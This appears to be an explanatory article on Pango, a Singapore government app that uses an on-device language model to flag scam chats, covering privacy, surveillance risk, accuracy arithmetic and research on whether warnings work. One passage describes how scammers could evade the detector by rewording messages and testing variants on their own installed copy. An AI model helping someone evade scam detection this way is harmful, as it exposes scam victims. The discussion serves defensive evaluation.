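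Scammers also use iMessage, Apple's messaging service. The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Phishing Scams Impersonating Dbs And Shopee Via Imessage* (2026) describes messages in which scammers pose as fraud investigators at the bank DBS or support staff at the online shop Shopee, warn of a pending transaction and urge the recipient to call a fake hotline. Even an iPhone version of Pango would need to cover iMessage to catch the first message, and to analyse speech to catch the call that follows.

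### Which phones and languages does it support?

The app needs at least Android 12 and 6 GB of memory (RAM), according to Radar Digital. On its Pango help page comparing the app with ScamShield, GovTech recommends the app for newer phones with 8 GB or more. The figures most likely differ because Standard Protection runs on 6 GB, while Enhanced Protection works best with 8 GB. GovTech hasn't confirmed this, but the app tells users whether their phone supports the enhanced setting.

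Memory is probably the stricter requirement. Most phones bought since Android 12 came out in 2021 can run it, but many cheap models have only 4 GB of memory. ScamShield's requirements are much looser. Its call blocking works on Android 10 and above, according to ScamShield's *System Requirements*, and people can use ScamShield to check or report a suspicious message on any system.

The language limit may leave out more people than the memory requirement, since English is only one of Singapore's four official languages, alongside Malay, Mandarin and Tamil. Pango may catch some scams in other languages because Gemma can handle many of them, but there is no guarantee. Even Google's more established detector, in its Messages app, may not cover Malay, Mandarin or Tamil. Google lists English, Arabic, French, German, Portuguese and Spanish for that detector, though it doesn't present this as a full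 list.

Older people are especially likely to need languages other than English. Goh Pei Ming, a minister of state at the home affairs ministry, said that many Singaporeans, "especially our seniors", wanted more language options on the ScamShield helpline, whose automated menu was only in English. The ministry planned to offer the menu in all four official languages in 2026, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Whether Police Will Implement Multilingual Features for the Scamshield Helpline*. Adding languages to Pango would take more work than translating a menu, because the developers would need new training examples in each language.

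A retired person who chats in Mandarin on an inexpensive phone may therefore get little from Pango, or be unable to install it. GovTech says ScamShield is the right choice for most people and Pango is an experimental extra.

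## What leaves the phone, and what must users take on trust?

According to GovTech, the only data that can leave the phone is scam reports the user submits and, if the user opts in, statistics about scam patterns. Users mostly have to trust GovTech on this, because its help pages on privacy don't mention published source code or an outside audit. Pango keeps its own copy of scanned messages for up to 28 days, which is a risk if someone steals or hacks the phone.

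### Where does a message go?

When the fake recruiter asks for her S$150 "processing fee", Pango takes the text from the notification, analyses it with the model downloaded during installation, and then saves the message on the phone. According to the Pango help page on the AI model, the text is not "written anywhere we can reach".

Users choose whether Pango keeps scanned messages for 7, 14 or 28 days before permanently deleting them, GovTech explains in *How long are scanned messages saved on my phone?*. GovTech recommends 14 days and doesn't offer an option to turn saving off. Someone who receives 200 messages a day would have about 2,800 saved in the app at the 14-day setting and 5,600 at the 28-day setting.

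The stated purpose of this history is to let users look back at an alert. It is unclear whether the detector also uses it, though Gemma can't assess a slow scam without the earlier messages. If the detector does use it, a user who chose to keep the history for 7 days would be less protected against a fake investment adviser who spends three weeks winning their trust, because Pango would have deleted the adviser's first messages before he asked for money.

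Deleting the app also deletes the message history, the settings and the user's "safe list", according to Pango's *What happens to my data if I delete the app?*. The safe list presumably contains senders the user has marked as trustworthy.

### What can the app send?

| Data | Does it leave the phone? | What the user controls |
|---|---|---|
| Scanned messages | No, according to GovTech | How long the app keeps them |
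| A reported message and the sender's number or handle | Yes, if the user submits a report | Whether to send it, after seeing what it contains |
| Aggregated information about scam patterns | Only with analytics on | Analytics are off by default |
| Technical data needed for operation | Possibly, according to Radar Digital | Unclear |

A scam report seems to include only the reported message, not the conversation around it. That limits what GovTech learns about the user, but makes the report harder to judge. A reviewer who receives only "Please pay the S$150 processing fee by 6 pm" can't tell that the sender had claimed to be offering a job. The reviewer might need several reports about the same phone number to be confident that the message is a scam.

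Users should read the preview before sending a report, because a scammer's message can contain the victim's own name or account number. They can't withdraw a report, even by deleting the app. Someone who reports a harmless message by mistake gives a government agency an innocent person's number. GovTech's help pages don't explain how long it keeps reports, whether they identify the user, or whether the police can get them.

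Analytics should reveal less, because they exclude message contents. How much less depends on what "aggregated" means. A phone might send a weekly count, such as three alerts about job scams, with an identifier for that phone. GovTech would then know that its user was probably a target. Or GovTech might see only the combined counts from thousands of phones.

A method called randomised response would protect users even if GovTech kept every answer. Each phone would privately toss a coin before answering the question "Did you show a job-scam alert this week?" On heads it would answer truthfully, and on tails it would toss again to choose yes or no. If 10% of phones had shown such an alert, about 30% would answer yes, with 5 points coming from the truthful half and 25 from the random half. GovTech could subtract the 25 points and double the remainder to recover the 10%. But a yes from any one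 phone would have only a one in four chance of being true. It is unclear whether Pango uses anything similar.

### Do the accounts agree?

GovTech's help pages differ slightly on what leaves the phone. Pango's *Can anyone else see my private messages?* describes a scam report as "the only information that ever leaves your phone". Pango's *What does the app do with my messages?* also lists analytics. The first page may be out of date, but it is a poor place for a mistake because people read it to decide whether to trust the app.

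Radar Digital adds that the app may send technical data necessary for its operation, but doesn't specify what. Some of this is unavoidable, such as revealing the phone's internet address to a server when downloading the model. Many apps also send crash reports, which typically include the phone's model, its Android version and where the program failed. A carelessly designed one could even include the message the app was processing when it crashed.

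The phrase "zero cloud data egress" in the post by Geewax and de Andrés therefore fairly describes how the detector analyses messages, but not everything the app can do.

The app's privacy policy should specify what the technical data includes. Google Play requires apps to have one, along with a "data safety" form that lists what they collect, though developers fill in the form themselves. GovTech can revise its *Privacy Statement* for ScamShield at any time, at its own discretion, and Pango's policy may well have a similar clause. Singapore's main privacy law, the Personal Data Protection Act, gives users little protection here because it doesn't apply to government agencies, which follow separate public-sector rules.

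### What can outsiders check?

Anyone can test whether detection works without the internet by turning off Wi-Fi and mobile data and asking a friend to send an SMS that imitates a scam. SMS doesn't need an internet connection, so the message still arrives. If Pango shows a warning, the phone must have analysed the text itself.

This test can't rule out that the app also sends the text somewhere once the phone is back online. A researcher could check by sending the phone thousands of long messages and measuring whether Pango's internet traffic grows with them. Encryption wouldn't hide the amount of traffic. But an app could make the increase harder to detect by delaying or compressing what it sends, and the result would apply only to the version tested.

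Cautious users can block Pango's internet access, using a setting on some Android phones or a firewall app on others. Scanning should continue, because it doesn't need a connection. These users couldn't submit reports, but they would rely less on GovTech's promise.

Publishing the app's source code would allow a more thorough check. Researchers could see from the code which data the app sends and when. To be sure that people were running the same code, they would also need to build the app from it and compare the result with the version on Google Play.

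Gemma turns text into a verdict and cannot send anything by itself. The rest of the app handles storage and internet traffic, so that is the code to inspect to find out what leaves the phone. Google has published Gemma's weights, but they contain no information about that code.

Updates are the hardest part to check. GovTech writes them, Google Play distributes them, and most phones install them automatically. Android asks the user before an app can read notifications, but it grants internet access without asking. A future version of Pango could start uploading messages without asking for a new permission. There is no sign that GovTech plans this, but an audit of today's app couldn't rule it out. Users can turn off automatic updates, but their detector would then cover only older scams.

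### What would a stolen or infected phone expose?

A thief who can't unlock the phone gets little, because Android encrypts the data stored on it. If the phone is unlocked, the thief could read the chats in WhatsApp anyway, so a second copy in Pango often makes little difference.

Pango's copies of messages add a privacy risk in two situations. First, if a user has set WhatsApp to require a fingerprint, a thief could read recent messages in Pango instead, unless it has a similar lock. Second, Pango may still have messages that no longer exist in WhatsApp. If a sender sets a message to disappear after 24 hours, Pango has already copied the text from the notification and could keep it for another 27 days. It could also keep messages that the sender deletes after a few minutes. GovTech doesn't mention removing these copies early.

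Malware is also a danger, as the Singapore Police Force cases involving older people's Android phones show. Android normally prevents one app from reading another's files, but malware that tricks the user into granting notification access can read new messages as they arrive, with or without Pango. Malware that takes over the whole phone could copy Pango's history, but it could copy WhatsApp's as well. Pango would again add to the damage mainly by exposing deleted messages.

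On 7 October 2026 Google announced AISeal, a protected environment for on-device AI that is meant to keep personal data safe even if an attacker has compromised Android itself, according to ケータイ Watch's *グーグル、Android新AI保護「AISeal」発表 OS乗っ取り時もデータ保護* (2026). There is no indication that Pango uses it. Using it would have limited benefit, because each message passes through Android's notification system before reaching Pango, and an attacker who controlled Android could read it there.

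For most people the 7-day or 14-day setting is a sensible choice. Users who discuss confidential matters in one app can also turn off scanning for that app only.

### What about the people who send the messages?

The user agrees to the scanning, but the people who message them don't. Someone who texts a friend about an illness can't know that an app on the friend's phone will analyse and save the message.

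This could become common in group chats even if few people install Pango. If 5% of people used it, a message to a group of 50 would reach at least one phone with Pango about 92% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴⁹), assuming users were spread randomly among groups.

The intrusion on the sender is small as long as the text stays on the phone. Anyone who sends a message accepts that the recipient can reread it, take a screenshot or show it to a relative, and spam filters have checked incoming email for decades without asking senders. Scammers have an especially weak claim to secrecy from their victims. The intrusion is more serious when the app keeps a message that its sender has deleted, or when a mistaken report sends an innocent person's words to GovTech, and in both cases the sender had no chance to refuse.

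### Does Pango weaken private messaging?

Client-side scanning means examining messages or files on a person's own device, before encryption or after decryption. Security researchers have argued over it since 2021, when Apple announced a plan to check photos that people were uploading to iCloud against a database of known child abuse images. Apple would have reviewed any account with enough matches and reported confirmed cases. It abandoned the plan in 2022.

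Fourteen security researchers, including Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson and Whitfield Diffie, argued against client-side scanning in *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), concluding that it "neither guarantees efficacious crime prevention nor prevents surveillance". A scanner that reports to the authorities defeats the purpose of end-to-end encryption without breaking it. It also runs on everyone's devices, not just those of criminal suspects. Criminals can learn to evade it, and attackers gain another program to exploit. Once the scanner exists, a government can demand that it look for something else.

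Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, applied this last argument to scam detection. In May 2024, Google demonstrated a tool that uses a model on the phone to listen for signs of fraud in calls. Whittaker wrote that it "lays the path for centralized, device-level client side scanning". She argued that such a tool could easily be extended from detecting scams to detecting people who seek reproductive care or workers who plan to expose their employer.

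Her argument is technically sound. Apple's scanner could only find images that resembled those in its database, but a language model can recognise a subject even when it is described in words the model has never encountered. The fine-tuning that taught Gemma to flag scams could teach it to flag plans for a protest if it used different examples. Nobody could detect the change by reading the new weights, so a researcher would have to find it by testing the model on the right kind of message.

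GovTech runs the detector on the phone because of the encryption. Jian Ming told GovTech's interviewer that the team wants to "push our defenses as close to the user as possible".

It is unclear whether any privacy researcher has examined Pango itself. In *Google teste une IA capable de démasquer les escrocs*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, Legouge (2026) called the technology promising but said it raised questions about confidentiality and how well it would work. Legouge, a journalist, was commenting generally on the October announcement and did not assess the app.

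### How far does the reply go?

Pango's defenders have a strong argument that it isn't surveillance today, because people choose to install it, it warns only them, and it reports nothing by itself. *Bugs in Our Pockets* concerns systems that reveal what they find to the authorities, whereas Pango, like a spam filter, warns the person who was going to read the message anyway.

Apple's experience supports the distinction. In 2021 it also announced a feature to warn children about nude images in its Messages app. Critics attacked a plan to notify the parents of younger children who viewed such images. Apple dropped the notifications and released the feature, which analysed images on the phone and left the decision to the child. It never released the photo scanner, which would have reported people.

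The reply is weaker on later changes to the app. To become a surveillance tool, Pango would need a model trained to detect something other than scams and a program that automatically sends alerts to a server. Both could arrive in an ordinary update. People could delete the app in response only if they found out and were still free to delete it.

TraceTogether, the contact-tracing app that GovTech built during the COVID-19 pandemic, is a relevant precedent. The government introduced it as voluntary in 2020 and assured people that it would use the data only for contact tracing. In January 2021 the government told Parliament that the police could also obtain the data for criminal investigations, and it emerged that they had already done so in a murder case. After a public outcry, Parliament limited police use by law to seven categories of serious crime. Later that year, people needed the app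 or a TraceTogether token to enter places such as shopping malls and workplaces.

Both of the assurances that matter for Pango, a limited purpose and voluntary use, failed with TraceTogether, an earlier app from the same agency. The pandemic put far more pressure on the government than scams do, and TraceTogether was meant to share data with the authorities when someone was infected, whereas Pango has no central store of messages for the police to request. Still, the episode shows that officials can abandon a sincere promise about how data will be used when they find it useful for something else.

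Pango's reach could grow sooner through a merger with ScamShield, which Wong says GovTech will explore. People who installed ScamShield to block calls might then receive an app that can also scan their chats. They would still have to grant notification access, but some would tap "Allow" without realising what had changed. GovTech could avoid this by leaving chat scanning off until the user turned it on from a separate screen.

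Compulsory scanning would be a much larger step, and there is no evidence that Singapore plans it. AsiaOne's *Combatting scams* (2026) reports that the government already requires WhatsApp, Telegram and five other messaging and conferencing services to make it harder for strangers to contact users and to stop fake accounts from impersonating officials. A service can do both by looking at accounts and contact patterns, without reading messages. If a later rule did require scanning, the government would already have a tested way to do it in Pango.

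## How accurate is it, and how many alerts would be false?

Nobody has published enough to answer either question. The only published figure is 89%, which appeared in a news article without an explanation of what it measures. False alerts could easily outnumber real ones, because most conversations are harmless. For example, if one conversation in 1,000 is a scam, a detector that catches 89% of scams and wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations gives about 11 false alerts for every real one.

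### Where does the 89% come from?

On 14 October, Punto Informatico wrote that Google had given no detailed figures on the detector's effectiveness or false alarms. On 4 November, Posttoday reported that the detector was 89% accurate at identifying scammers and issuing alerts, but didn't give a source for the figure or explain who ran the test or on which messages. GovTech or Google may have given reporters the figure around the launch of the beta. But Radar Digital gave no accuracy figure in its article from the same day, and noted that nobody had independently verified how well the app works in broad use.

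The figure is also ambiguous because the Thai word in the article, *maen yam*, can mean accuracy (the share of all verdicts that are right) or precision (the share of alerts that concern real scams). The same detector can score 89% on one and below 1% on the other. Readers can't interpret the figure without knowing which one Posttoday meant and what the test contained.

On its *Scam prevention* page, GovTech gives a false-positive rate below 0.1% for SATIS, its system for finding scam websites. But that figure includes human checks, which aren't possible for private chats. For Pango, GovTech warns only that the AI "will sometimes get it wrong in both directions", on its help page about missed messages.

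### Recall, false alarms and precision

Anyone judging the detector needs three numbers:

- **Recall** is the share of real scams that the detector flags. If it flags 89 of 100 scams, its recall is 89%.
- **The false-positive rate** is the share of harmless conversations that it flags. If it flags 10 of 1,000 harmless chats, the rate is 1%.
- **Precision** is the share of alerts that concern real scams. If 4 of 10 alerts are about scams, precision is 40%.

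Precision is the chance that an alert is right, so it is the measure that matters most to someone who has just received one. It depends on how common scams are as well as how good the detector is.

Take 100,000 conversations, of which 100 are scams. This scam rate is an assumption. Police figures can't supply the real one, because they leave out the many attempts that nobody reports. With a recall of 89%, the detector flags 89 of the scams and misses 11. The number of false alerts depends on how it treats the other 99,900 conversations:

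| False-positive rate | Real alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 89 | about 100 | 47% |
| 1% | 89 | 999 | 8% |
| 11% | 89 | 10,989 | 0.8% |

The last row assumes that "89% accurate" means the detector is right about 89% of scams and 89% of harmless chats. Someone with 30 active conversations a month would then get about three false alerts a month. At a false-alert rate of 1%, they would get about one every three months, and at 0.1%, about one every three years.

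Accuracy is a poor measure when scams are this rare. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector classifies about 99% of conversations correctly, yet 92% of its alerts are false. An app that never showed an alert would be 99.9% accurate but catch no scams.

If Posttoday meant precision, the figure could be excellent, but only if scams were as rare in the test as they are in real life. In that case, 89% precision would mean 89 real alerts and 11 false ones in the example, a false-positive rate of about 0.01%. But developers often test on roughly equal numbers of scams and harmless messages. In a test with 1,000 of each, a detector that flagged 890 scams and 110 harmless messages would also have 89% precision, but its false-positive rate would be 11%. On real phones, it would perform as in the last row of the table.

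A short formula gives the ratio of real to false alerts for any detector:

real alerts ÷ false alerts = (scams ÷ harmless conversations) × (recall ÷ false-positive rate)

Recall has to be 999 times the false-positive rate for half of all alerts in this example to be real. With 89% recall, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.09%, or one false alert in roughly 1,100 harmless conversations.

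By the same formula, a detector is more precise if it concentrates on conversations where scams are common. Suppose 1 in 50 chats with unknown numbers is a scam. With the same 89% recall and 1% false-positive rate, 64% of the alerts in those chats would be real, compared with 8% across all chats. This is a good reason for Pango to treat chats with strangers as riskier than chats with saved contacts, even though some victims save the scammer's number.

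Anyone who publishes a false-positive rate should also say whether it is per check or per conversation. Pango links successive messages from the same sender and judges the conversation as a whole, according to *用AI分析手机聊天示警诈骗 政府科技局推新应用Pango* (2026), an article in Singapore's Chinese-language daily Lianhe Zaobao. It may therefore judge a long chat many times. If each check had a 1% chance of a false alert and the checks were independent, 50 checks would produce at least one false alert in 39% of harmless chats. In practice, checks of the same chat would tend to give similar results, so the share would be lower, but still well above 1%.

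### How do small models do in tests?

The most similar public model to GovTech's is a hobby project. *Scam Sentinel*, by Alice0914, describes a version of Gemma 4 E2B, one of the smallest Gemma models, that the developer fine-tuned with LoRA for a 2026 hackathon. The download page for a compressed 3.4 GB version, *gemma4-scam* by alicek0914, lists a false-positive rate of 1.1% and an F1 score of 86.1% on 300 real samples. F1 is an average of precision and recall that falls sharply if either is low. These two figures imply that the model caught about 77% of the scams, unless the test contained very few of them.

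In a test of 300 samples, a false-positive rate of 1.1% means at most three false alarms. Two false alarms in 180 harmless messages, for example, would be consistent with a true rate between about 0.3% and 4%. In the 100,000 conversations above, that range would mean between about 300 and 4,000 false alerts. To show that a detector's rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 harmless conversations with no false alarms.

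Fine-tuned models can get almost perfect scores on curated data. In *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (2026), a fine-tuned model misclassified only 4 of 1,426 scam examples, while GPT-4o and Gemini often confused one type of scam with another. This shows that the model can sort scams well, but it doesn't show how often the model would flag a harmless chat. Two of the fine-tuned models in the paper have almost 11 billion parameters. Even at 4 bits per weight, each would need more than 5 GB of memory, too much for the phones that Pango supports.

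Results on messages from real phones are much worse. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), an analysis of mobile scams that people had posted about on Reddit, found that language models raised too many false alarms to be used in messaging apps. The models often detected scams built around a link, such as fake postal or toll notices, but did poorly on scams that try to get the recipient to reply, and fine-tuning didn't solve the problem.

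That finding matters for Pango because conversational scams usually begin by getting a reply. But Pango could still succeed later in the chat, when the scammer asks for money.

### Does analysing the whole conversation help?

The best results come from a system far too large for a phone. Adnan, Manjunath and Khare (2026), in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory*, used DeepSeek-V3.1, a model with 671 billion parameters. Their system summarises a conversation after three messages and assigns it a threat level. It then updates the summary every five messages if it finds no threat, and every two if the threat is high. The summary keeps early claims, such as "I'm a recruiter", available without reprocessing the whole chat.

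The test used 278 conversations, of which 128 were scams of eight types, including fake job offers, romance scams and investment fraud. The system caught 126 of the scams and wrongly flagged 4 of the 150 harmless conversations, a false-positive rate of 2.7%. Checking single messages missed 94 of those 126 scams, which the system caught only by analysing the whole conversation. This supports the Singapore project's central idea that a detector should judge how a conversation develops.

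The system's precision in the test was 96.9%, but nearly half of the test conversations were scams. With the same recall and false-positive rate, the 100,000 conversations in the earlier example would produce about 98 correct alerts and 2,660 false ones, a precision below 4%. The test was too small to estimate the false-positive rate precisely. Adnan and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 1.0% to 6.7%, which corresponds to a precision between about 9% and 1.4% in that example.

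The harmless conversations were probably also easier to classify than those on a real phone. Public collections of dialogues for training and testing chatbots supplied 135 of the 150. Only 15 were deliberately difficult, such as a real fraud alert from a bank or a colleague's gift-card request that the recipient had verified. Real chats contain many blunt requests for money and bank details, so a test with more such requests might produce many more false alarms.

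A small model on a phone will probably do worse than Adnan and colleagues' system at following a long conversation, although fine-tuning on local scams could narrow the gap. Pango also has less information, because it gets only the incoming messages that produce notifications, while their system received both sides of each conversation.

### How early can a detector recognise a scam?

Adnan and colleagues also tested their system on 83 real romance scams, after removing all messages that followed the payment or the discovery of the fraud. The remaining conversations had a median length of 469 messages. The system flagged all 83, half of them by the sixth message, which would leave the victim plenty of time to withdraw before any request for money.

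But this collection contained no harmless conversations. A detector that flagged every chat with a stranger after three messages would also have caught all 83 scams, and sooner. To show that early detection works, researchers would have to include harmless chats between people getting to know each other online and count how many the system had flagged by the sixth message. The scammers also posed as military officers, doctors, oil workers and celebrities, which are well-known roles in romance fraud that a language model may recognise at once. A fake recruiter's first messages are much harder to tell from a real recruiter's.

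*Beyond Detection* (Xu, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) describes a better test of timing. The researchers created 300 conversations about renting a home, 240 scams and 60 legitimate ones. The legitimate ones included application fees, delayed viewings and requests for documents, which also occur in scams. Five language models followed each conversation in up to five steps. At each step, the model chose whether to let the conversation continue, advise the user to verify something, warn the user or stop the conversation. The researchers had marked the first message that made a dangerous request, so they could check whether a model had intervened before it.

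The best of the five models intervened at some point in 96.3% of the scams, while the worst never intervened. All five were general-purpose models, so the results can't be used to predict how a fine-tuned Gemma would perform. They show that a general ability to handle language isn't always enough, and that much of a detector's accuracy may have to come from fine-tuning.

Some models also intervened for the wrong reason. In one type of scam, the landlord and the flat are real, but the scammer redirects the deposit to an unauthorised account. A model might flag the deposit as risky without detecting the change of account. This matters for Pango because its alerts explain why a conversation looks suspicious. A victim who gets the wrong explanation might confirm that the landlord is real and then pay the scammer.

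A detector can flag a scam before the conversation ends but still too late to help the victim. *Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (2026), a study of scam phone calls, found that a model could make useful predictions from the first part of a call. But the data didn't mark when the fraud began, so the researchers couldn't measure how long the model took to react to it. A detector for chats could have the same problem. By one measure, an alert 90% of the way through a conversation counts as "early", even if the victim paid halfway through.

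*PreScam* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger collection. The researchers filtered 177,989 reports from the public down to 11,573 conversational scams and labelled the scammer's tactics and the victim's responses at each turn. Language models could pick up some signs of a scam but struggled to track how the risk grew from one turn to the next. Given these findings and the mixed results in the housing test, Pango may not reliably give a warning in the first few days of a slow scam, and the request for money remains the most likely trigger for one.

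### What happens when scammers change their wording?

Scammers will adapt to any detector that many people use. *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* (2026) summarises earlier work by Chang and colleagues, which showed that small edits to a scam message can greatly reduce a language model's ability to recognise it. Scammers can find such edits without understanding how the model works, by trying different versions of a message and keeping the ones that succeed.

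Running the detector on the phone makes such trials easier. Anyone with a suitable Android phone can install Pango, send it messages from another phone and note which ones trigger an alert. A company that filters messages on its own servers could notice an account that sends 200 variations of the same text. GovTech can't notice this because the messages never reach it, which also protects ordinary users' privacy.

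Developers can train a model on reworded scams to make it more robust. *Scam Shield* (2025) describes one attempt, in which a program rewrote scam messages to look more legitimate while keeping their main content. The researchers then fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, chosen because it was bad at recognising such messages. The training set contained 20,000 messages, split evenly between ordinary scams, reworded scams and harmless messages. In the full system, several models classify each message independently, and a majority vote decides the preliminary verdict.

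Having several models vote can help because a message reworded to fool one may not fool the others. But running several models would use more of a phone's memory and battery power. Training on polite, professional-looking scams could also cause more false alarms, because real employers and landlords write that way too.

AI-written scams aren't necessarily harder to detect. A language model wrote 18 of the 128 scams in Adnan and colleagues' main test, and the system caught all 18. The two scams it missed were real ones. With only 18 examples, the true miss rate for AI-written scams could still be as high as about 15%. AI removes clumsy grammar and other traditional signs of fraud, but a detector that looks for manipulation doesn't depend on those.

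Xu and colleagues tested this more directly by writing the same housing scams in three styles: openly suspicious, neutral and professional. Some models were more sensitive to style than others, so it is possible to build a detector that isn't easily fooled by professional wording. GovTech could run a similar test by rewriting local scams in several styles and comparing its model's recall for each.

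Rewording can't hide everything about a scam, because the scammer eventually needs money, a password or some other action from the victim. An employer who charges for a job is suspicious however politely he asks. But scammers can make the request where Pango can't read it, such as in a phone call.

### Why might Pango do worse than its test scores?

A model can score well on old or artificial scams partly because it has trained on nearly identical messages. Scammers reuse scripts, so a collection of reports may contain the same fake job offer dozens of times with different names. If developers divide the collection at random, some copies go into the training set and others into the test set. It is fairer to divide the reports by date, for example by training on scams reported before July and testing on those reported afterwards, because the app always has to judge messages written after its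 training.

Synthetic conversations tend to present the evidence clearly and in a sensible order, because whoever writes them knows that the scam has to be recognisable. Real people change the subject, send half a sentence and come back three days later. *Before the Warning Comes Too Late* acknowledges a similar weakness in its own test, whose scripted dialogues and synthetic speech lacked the interruptions, accents and background noise of real calls. Xu and colleagues' scammers also followed a fixed script whatever the model did, whereas a real scammer can invent an explanation for a warning if the victim mentions it.

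Real reports make a better test, but if the test and training examples both come from them, recall measures only how well the detector finds the kinds of scam that people notice and report. Scams that victims never recognise or are too ashamed to report would be missing from both sets of examples.

The beta could help show how many alerts are false. Lianhe Zaobao reported that Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state at the digital ministry, invited the public to try the app and give feedback. Users can often tell when an alert about a friend or a real employer is wrong, and if enough of them report these mistakes, GovTech can estimate precision, the share of alerts that are correct. But users who volunteer feedback may not be typical, and a victim who still trusts the scammer would report a correct alert as a mistake.

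Recall is much harder to measure this way, because nobody notices a missing alert until someone discovers the scam. GovTech could ask victims who go to the police whether they had Pango installed and whether it warned them. It could also recruit volunteers to let researchers examine their chats, which would also provide realistic harmless conversations.

### What can retraining fix?

The continuous training that Siew describes works best when scammers change their story, such as by impersonating a new agency or inventing a new kind of fee. It can also reduce particular false alarms. If the app keeps flagging a clinic's appointment reminders, developers can add similar reminders to the training data as harmless examples.

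Scammers can use a new story freely until someone reports it and the updated model reaches people's phones. By then, they may be using a different story.

Training on known scams can also make a model too specialised. Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, found that general language models were better than fine-tuned ones at recognising scams they had not seen before. This is consistent with the almost perfect scores of fine-tuned models on curated data, because fine-tuning helps most when the test resembles the training examples, and new scams don't. A sensible test would be to leave some types of scam out of training and check whether the model can still recognise them.

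Each new version needs a full test before release, including on harmless chats. Training the model on examples of a new job scam might help it recognise the scam, but also make it flag more messages from real recruiters. If recall rose from 89% to 93% while the false-positive rate rose from 0.5% to 1%, the detector would catch 4 more scams in the 100,000 conversations but also produce about 500 more false alerts.

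Retraining can't help the detector recognize a scam when the messages contain no evidence of one, as in the fake recruiter's first two days of chat. It also doesn't change how rare scams are, so even a 1% false-positive rate will still produce far more false alerts than real ones.

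## Do warnings stop people from being scammed?

Warnings probably stop some people, but few studies have measured how many, and GovTech has published no results on how Pango's alerts affect users. An alert is most likely to help someone who is hurried or already unsure. It is least likely to help a victim who trusts the scammer, and these victims can lose their life savings.

### What does the user see?

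When Pango flags the fake recruiter's demand for a fee, it shows an alert with the reasons for suspicion. It doesn't block the recruiter or delete the message, so the user can still reply and pay.

Pango's *What should I do if a message is flagged as suspicious?* advises users not to reply, click links or call numbers in the message. If the message might be real, they should contact the supposed sender through an official website or a number they already have. They can also call the ScamShield helpline, 1799, at any hour.

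Users can report a message if they believe the alert. The app first masks any national identity number in the text, and GovTech may add the sender to official blocklists after checking, according to Pango's *What exactly gets sent when I report a message?*. If users think the alert is wrong, they can tap "Mark as Safe", which dismisses the warning and stops the app from flagging that sender again, according to Pango's *What happens if a safe message gets flagged by mistake?*.

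GovTech describes an alert as "a prompt to slow down, not a guarantee" on Pango's help page about missed messages, and tells users not to take the absence of an alert as a guarantee either.

### Do warnings change what people do?

The study closest to Pango's situation is a small one from July 2026, in which Adnan and colleagues had 45 people try their conversational scam detector. Participants chose a safe action in 86.7% of 270 responses to scam warnings, but the group included no one who went without warnings for comparison. In a separate group of 100 people without the detector, 83% said they would pause and verify when someone pressed them for money or secrecy. The two groups answered different questions, so the gap between the figures doesn't measure the detector's effect. The second result does suggest that most people choose the cautious answer in a study even without a detector,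 when they have no money at stake and no relationship with the scammer.

In a much larger trial, Bird and Mazer (2026, *Uganda IVR Fraud Policy Brief*) tested a fraud-prevention game with 27,162 Ugandans who use mobile money. Players practised responding to scams in an interactive audio story over the phone. Six to nine months later, they had lost 20% less to fraud than untrained users. SMS reminders alone made no difference to people who hadn't played. A reminder is weaker than a Pango alert, which concerns a particular message and arrives while the scammer is writing. Still, the trial suggests that an alert may work better if the user has practised what to do next.

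In a user study for *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (2025), AI-written explanations did not make participants better at identifying scams, although some participants found them helpful, especially for job scams. The reasons Pango gives might therefore make its alerts more welcome without making users better at spotting scams.

The most realistic experiment had too few victims to settle the question. For *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (2024), Sharevski, Evans and colleagues cold-called 72 people, half of them legally blind, with an imitation scam that told them to press 1. Some first heard a shorter or longer spoken warning. Only two people pressed 1, and both had heard the longer warning. One had trouble with a screen reader, and the other wanted to waste the scammer's time. Nobody in the group without a warning pressed 1, so the experiment couldn't show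 that warnings reduce compliance, despite the paper's title.

Banks and police say that payment warnings have saved large sums. Finextra's *NAB scam warnings help Australians abandon suspect payments* reports that in two months, National Australia Bank customers abandoned A$48.5 million of payments after seeing alerts. Some of those payments may have been legitimate, and some customers may have paid later in another way.

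In Singapore, police and banks text people who appear to be in the middle of a scam. They sent over 32,800 alerts to more than 26,000 victims in 2025, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Scams and Cybercrime Fell by Almost a Quarter in 2025* (2026). The police credit these operations with averting S$267.5 million in losses, or about S$10,300 per victim. In the first half of 2026, another 11,700 messages went to more than 9,180 victims, and the police estimate that this averted a further S$99.5 million in losses. The true effect depends on how much those people would have lost without a message, which could only be shown by comparing them with similar people who weren't texted.

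The Central Bank of Ireland planned a comparison of this kind for a payment app, registered as *Experimental evidence on Educational Tips and Warnings within a Digital Payment App* (2024). GovTech could run a similar trial by randomly giving volunteers different alert designs and comparing their later losses. About 0.6% of Singapore's residents report a scam each year, so the trial would need roughly 60,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 20% difference within a year.

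### Can an alert break the scammer's pressure?

An alert can interrupt a victim who is hurrying to meet a deadline, and the interruption may matter more than the information it contains. Nearly one in three scam victims in Australia sensed danger but went ahead, according to Commonwealth Bank research cited in Martin's *Scam alert*. An alert gives such a person a reason to stop and call someone.

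A warning can also arrive before the user has any doubts. In the study by Adnan and colleagues, participants recognised 69% of the scams they eventually caught later in the conversation than the detector did.

But a warning has to interrupt people to make them pause. *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation* (2020) cites an earlier study of browser warnings in which 79% of participants heeded warnings that blocked the page until they made a choice, but only 13% heeded warnings that appeared alongside the page. An ordinary Pango notification is more like a warning alongside the page, because the user can swipe it away or never look at it. If the user grants the optional permission to display over other apps, Pango's warnings become more like the ones that block the page.

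People may not read a warning even when it is on their screen. In a British survey for the fraud-prevention company Tunic Pay, only 33% of adults said they read fraud warnings before paying, according to The Paypers' *Research by Tunic Pay Opinium shows banks scam warnings fail*. The company has an interest in showing that banks' existing warnings fail, and respondents may misremember what they read.

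### Will users stop noticing the alerts?

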